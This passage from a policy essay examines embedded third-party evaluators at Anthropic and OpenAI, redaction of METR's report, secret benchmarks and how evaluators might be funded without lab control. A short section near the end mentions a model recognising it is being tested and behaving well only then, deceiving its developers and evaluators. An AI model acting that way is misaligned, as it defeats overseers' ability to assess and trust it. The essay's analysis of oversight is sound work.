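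OpenAI's arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and any further access they request. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the programme much more restrictive than the pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

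Goodfire's role differs most from an audit. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might later sell itself to a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even after turning down one approach.

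Some of the limits have sensible purposes. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents an evaluator from publishing office rumours, but an employee's warning may never reach the public if no document supports it and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

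The labs wanted more control than their public statements suggested. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One said the talks covered having lab employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. An observer might prevent leaks but could also discourage staff from speaking frankly.

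### What redaction did to METR's report

The first detailed results from Anthropic show both the value of deep access and the drawback of redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

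That is a legitimate concern, particularly for a company worried about the pace of AI development. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they cannot see it, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points where an independent second opinion would help most. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that AI safety standards cannot develop if everyone relies on judgments they cannot inspect.

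METR did at least have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo and Transluce obtained similar rights from OpenAI. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so that someone outside the company's management can compare the two versions. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, so this is a weaker check than giving the full report to a regulator.

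Access to private documents also let METR find a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that no outsider could have seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the public report in August said AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two was still plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

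Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out an uncertainty that mattered for judging whether the company had crossed a danger threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

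Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to do this work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that METR works in a research centre that hosts some lab staff. Accountants, by comparison, would usually have to withdraw from auditing someone they had lived with or dated.

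METR's record is the best answer to this criticism. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other objections, it said Anthropic's staff survey used too small a sample. An evaluator that wrote only what its host wanted would not have published that. Still, Anthropic kept working with METR afterward, so this does not show what either side would do if a finding threatened a major product launch.

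### Secret questions and open procedures

Embedded evaluators can examine a lab's safety claims, but buyers comparing models still need benchmarks that labs cannot train on. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions and answers secret while publishing what skill it is meant to measure, how it is scored and what evidence links the scores to that skill.

The College Board, which owns the SAT, a US college admission test, has long protected the live questions while publishing detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. In its 2006 test of face recognition software, NIST similarly ran every vendor's software on the same secret data in the same environment and published the results.

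*The Benchmark Ceiling* supports the same division with a formula for how well an item distinguishes between leading models:

usefulness of an item = φ(difficulty − best models' capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when the item's difficulty matches what the best models can do. Exposure runs from 0 for a fully protected item to 1 for one that labs or models can fully predict. If exposure is 0.6, the item loses 60% of its usefulness. Secrecy keeps exposure low, but it cannot stop an item from becoming too easy.

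The main objection to secret test questions is that outsiders cannot check them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that a company running a private benchmark may shape it to favour paying clients. Secrecy can also hide honest mistakes. OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to be broken, and Datacurve had already found faults in the same benchmark. If the tasks had been secret, neither company could have found these faults, and labs might have gone on competing on faulty questions.

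A benchmark's owner could reduce this problem by letting independent experts inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If they check 60 items from a large pool and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the items are faulty. The owner must not choose the sample, just as Gujarat's plants did not choose which readings the agency repeated. The owner could also publish retired items, which would let everyone check old results without damaging the current test.

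Inspectors would find wrong answers more easily than a biased selection of topics. Publishing the test's design helps expose such bias, since anyone can then object that the test has too much coding or too little medicine. But labs can also learn from a published design what to train for. Truong and colleagues describe a possible remedy from economic theory, in which the evaluator announces two sets of weights and later chooses one at random, so nobody knows the final weights in advance. In the earlier example, lab A's model scored 80 in coding and 60 in writing. A random choice between 70/30 and 30/70 weights would give it either 74 or 66, so the lab would have more reason to improve the model's writing as well. To keep chance from deciding the ranking, the evaluator could afterwards publish the scores under both sets of weights.

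### Rules that evaluators set for themselves

Gujarat's auditors competed by offering cheap reports, and competition could similarly push AI evaluators to ask less of labs. Evaluators can limit this pressure by agreeing on conditions they will all insist on.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a body for organisations that test AI models, has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions evaluators need for their work. Transluce says it will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. It will also report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If every evaluator reported its conditions in the same format, readers could compare how much access each lab allowed and how much each evaluator requested.

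Evaluators cannot force a lab to accept their shared rules. A lab could hire a consultancy that hasn't adopted them, or do without an evaluator. The right to explain redactions is more common than most conditions, and METR, Apollo and Transluce all have it. Labs may have found it easy to grant because it doesn't require them to release the redacted evidence.

METR has stricter funding rules. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and that it cannot accept donations made by employees of leading labs or at their direction. It discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. Epoch AI, by contrast, responded to complaints about FrontierMath's hidden sponsor by promising to tell contributors more clearly at the outset about funding and access to data. Such a rule lets mathematicians refuse to write problems for a lab and lets readers discount a sponsored result, but it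 does not remove any advantage the sponsor gets from seeing the problems.

A regular timetable can also limit a lab's influence. A lab that asks for a review only when it has a model to launch can choose a favourable moment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* instead assessed the participating companies over the same period and covered their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. The companies still approved which of their non-public information could appear in the report.

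### Which failures remain

The next table matches safeguards to the failures they can prevent, and gives their current status.

| Failure | Safeguard | Current status |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator softens its findings to keep a client | An outside body assigns, pays and re-checks evaluators | Some evaluators refuse fees, but labs still choose them |
| A lab hides its bad scores | It commits to a list of tests in advance and publishes every result | Not a general practice |
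| A lab blocks an unwelcome finding | The evaluator has a right to publish | Anthropic and OpenAI accept this, with redactions |
| Redactions mislead readers | The evaluator can say how they affected its conclusions | METR, Apollo and Transluce have this right |
| A lab trains on the questions | An outside body keeps them secret | Common, but some sponsors have access |
| Secret questions contain errors | Independent experts inspect a random sample | No common rule |
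| A rival's model gets a poor harness | Each lab recommends settings for its own model, or all models use the same harness | Varies by benchmark |
| Readers do not know who paid | The benchmark's author discloses funding at the start | Epoch AI has promised this for its own work |

Anthropic and OpenAI have most readily accepted safeguards that concern safety claims. OpenAI's first assessments, for example, focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They could reveal that a model deceives its developers, but their stated aims don't include checking whether a launch page omits a strong rival or whether OpenAI tested its own model with a better harness. Selective disclosure and unequal harnesses could therefore continue even at a lab with many independent evaluators.

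None of the safeguards in the table determines what is worth measuring. Even an honest auditor in Gujarat measured only the pollutants on the form, and an evaluator at OpenAI can examine only what the agreement covers. OpenAI chose the training run that METR will study, although METR can set its own priorities within it. Apollo will list the questions it could not assess, which helps readers notice gaps in the work it agreed to do, but readers would still need to ask whether that work addressed the right questions.

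An outside body could give every model the same harness, keep all the benchmark items secret and publish every score, and still test mainly the skills in which one lab leads. If several bodies chose tests separately, it would be harder for any one lab to influence them all. If evaluators also published a separate score for each skill, users could weight the skills to suit their own work. But neither remedy can identify a correct set of skills to test, because customers and governments want different things from a model.

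A model that behaves well only during tests could also mislead an honest lab and an honest evaluator. Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the reasons for wanting deeper access. Access to training records and internal use gives evaluators more chances to notice any difference in behaviour, but does not guarantee that they will.

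Outsiders may also struggle to repeat an embedded evaluator's work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training), according to EconoTimes. She added that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Two labs could therefore both have excellent evaluators and still produce findings that are hard to compare.

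### Who could pay without gaining control

METR gets its money from foundations, individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office, so a lab cannot pressure it by threatening to stop paying. But METR also receives what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies, meaning free use of their models. Transluce likewise takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. An evaluator that depends on a lab for models or computing can lose much of its capacity to work if the lab withdraws that support.

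Donations may also be too small or unpredictable to support evaluators at every large lab. Suppose five labs each need a team of six, and each evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and management. That comes to $2.4 million per lab, or $12 million in total. If the labs had combined revenue of $120 billion, a levy of 0.01% would cover it. The salaries would therefore cost the labs little relative to their revenue, though computing could add a great deal.

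A levy would not make evaluators independent if each lab could still choose who received its share. In Gujarat, the central pool paid the auditor a fee that the plant could not change as a reward or punishment, and the plant could not dismiss the auditor. An AI fund would need the same separation, with evaluators assigned by a board that did not answer to the labs. The fund should also buy evaluators' computing time so that they no longer depend on gifts from the companies they test.

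A voluntary fund would be easier to start, but if three labs contributed equally, any one of them could cut the budget by a third by leaving after a bad report. Paying contributions several years in advance would weaken this threat, and a compulsory levy would mostly remove it. Taxpayers could pay instead, but evaluators would then need protection from politicians who wanted to help or punish a particular company.

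Anthropic's draft bill left out the shared funding and random assignment that its June framework had suggested. EconoTimes reports that the company aims to finish a proposal by 15 December 2026 for how governments could fund embedded evaluators and keep them independent. The proposal will be easier to judge if it specifies who would choose the evaluators as well as who would pay them.

Random assignment would be hard to introduce immediately because few organisations can do this work. If labs also barred evaluators from working at two companies at once, as Reuters says they have discussed, five labs would need five qualified evaluators before assignments could be randomised. Repeating a sample of tests requires fewer people. Labs could keep their current evaluators for now, while a fund pays a second organisation to re-run a random fifth of each evaluator's tests.

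Benchmarks would also need permanent funding. If writing and checking a difficult question costs $2,000, a secret pool of 500 questions costs $1 million, and replacing them costs another $1 million whenever models master them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* calls for sustained public or quasi-public investment for this reason, along with governance independent of the labs. A one-off grant would buy a good test that might be useless within a year or two, and its owner would then need more money. If only a lab were willing to provide it, the terms of that deal would matter as much as they did for FrontierMath.
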